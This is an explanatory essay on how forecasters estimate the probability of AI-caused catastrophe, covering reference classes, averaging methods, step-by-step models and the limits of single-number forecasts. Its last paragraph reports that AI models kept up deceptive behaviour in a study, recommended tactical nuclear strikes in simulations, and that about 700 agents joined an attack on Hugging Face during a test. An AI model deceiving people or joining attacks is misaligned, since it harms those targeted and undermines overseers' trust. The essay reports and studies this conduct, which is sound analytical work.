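Estimates of AI risk can draw on relevant history even without past AI catastrophes. Freitas Groff places the arrival of superhuman AI in several larger classes. One includes other threats that people have said could cause extinction, such as asteroids and supernovas. Another is new species far more intelligent than those already present. He also uses past inventions, defective products and accidents with existing AI systems. His starting probabilities for extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

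The results over 50 years depend heavily on the reference class. Known extinction threats give an average of 0.005%, product defects 2.3%, past inventions 3.9% and intelligent species 6.7%. Estimates within a class can vary just as widely. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Counting only humans as a relevant case gives 50%. Counting all eight species of great ape gives 6.3%, because the others caused no such extinctions, and counting 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

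Some of his calculations use the same convention as the nuclear estimates. If none of n threatening inventions has caused extinction, adding half an event gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will. The probability is 6.3% with seven inventions and 0.6% with 80. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to count dynamite, nuclear reactors and gene editing as threatening inventions, much as an analyst of nuclear war has to decide which pairs of states to count as rivals.

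The choice of average matters even more. With his weights, the arithmetic mean over all the classes is about 3.8% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. In Rodriguez's nuclear estimate, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the figure for any nuclear war from 1.1% to 0.8%. The same problem affects AI estimates built from steps. Froolow, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

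Freitas Groff says he chose the classes and weights by judgement, but he defends the exercise as a way to show which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Someone who expects AI to treat humans as humans treated mammoths will get a much higher number than someone who compares AI with an asteroid. This helps explain why people disagree, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the classes don't limit the answer the way a long record of car accidents does.

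His results also depend on which outcome he estimates. The same exercise implies that superhuman AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources. Someone worried about permanent loss of control could reasonably start from a much higher figure than someone worried only about extinction.

### How to divide up the possibilities

An estimate built from steps can change even if the evidence stays the same. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk*, shows this with a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if scientific barriers prevent very powerful AI, if people ban it, if its goals are safe, or if people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

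Grossi points out that some ways of controlling AI would depend on safe AI, and others on a successful ban. Those methods can't work once safe goals and bans have failed. If they make up two-thirds of the possible methods, the chance that people keep control at the last step falls from one-half to one-sixth, and the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

The model may also leave out ways to survive. Adding a single category for unknown ones, again with a 50% chance, halves the original figure to 3.1%. If the category contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.39%. The highest result is 27 times the lowest, with no new information about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown category a number or even a range.

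Hellman had the same difficulty with nuclear war. His chain covers only a crisis over Cuba, and his figure for all causes of war is between 2 and 50 times its result. A count of past nuclear wars avoids this problem because it includes every route to war that was open during the period, even those nobody has thought of. It can't cover routes that have opened since, such as a failure in newly automated command systems, so for those the analyst needs a list of possibilities too.

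### What a single number hides

Defenders of numerical forecasts of unprecedented events reply that people forecast these events anyway. A minister who calls a risk negligible has also estimated it, but with a word that readers may interpret as anything from 5% to one in a billion. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a related objection, asking how they can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably.

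Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major AI-assisted cyberattack, which she thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original figure. The same check works for nuclear forecasts that depend on a war over Taiwan, but estimates that pass it can still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

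The objection to single numbers is stronger when readers can't tell how little evidence supports them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible star supports only a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, which Lohn calls "Belief". The chance could be as high as 4 in 6, which he calls "Plausibility", because the three hidden sides might all have stars. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1 in 3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

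Lohn argues that the uncertainty in AI risk comes mostly from not knowing what is on the die, rather than from chance in how it lands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reaches a similar view and gives the lack of historical data as one cause. In a study Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. An estimate of 25% could come from someone who thinks the evidence settles the odds, or from someone who has hardly any evidence and leans slightly towards safety. Policymakers should treat those two answers very differently.

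The same distinction is useful for nuclear war and pandemics. A 0.4% yearly chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 is based partly on evidence about how often such pandemics occur. A 0.07% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 is based mainly on beliefs about what would happen after a war unlike any that has happened. A reader who saw both figures in a table could not tell from it that the pandemic figure had much more evidence behind it.

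By 2026, people who estimate AI risk also have measurements and incidents to use. Lohn cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Such evidence is relevant to questions that Carlsmith had to judge almost entirely by argument, including whether AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend. It cannot be turned into a rate of catastrophe, because nobody knows what share of these incidents could grow into one. The same is true of nuclear false alarms. When Freitas Groff extrapolated from serious AI incidents to an event that kills eight billion people, he got a chance of at most 0.1%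 over 50 years, and he described the fit as "tenuous and poor".
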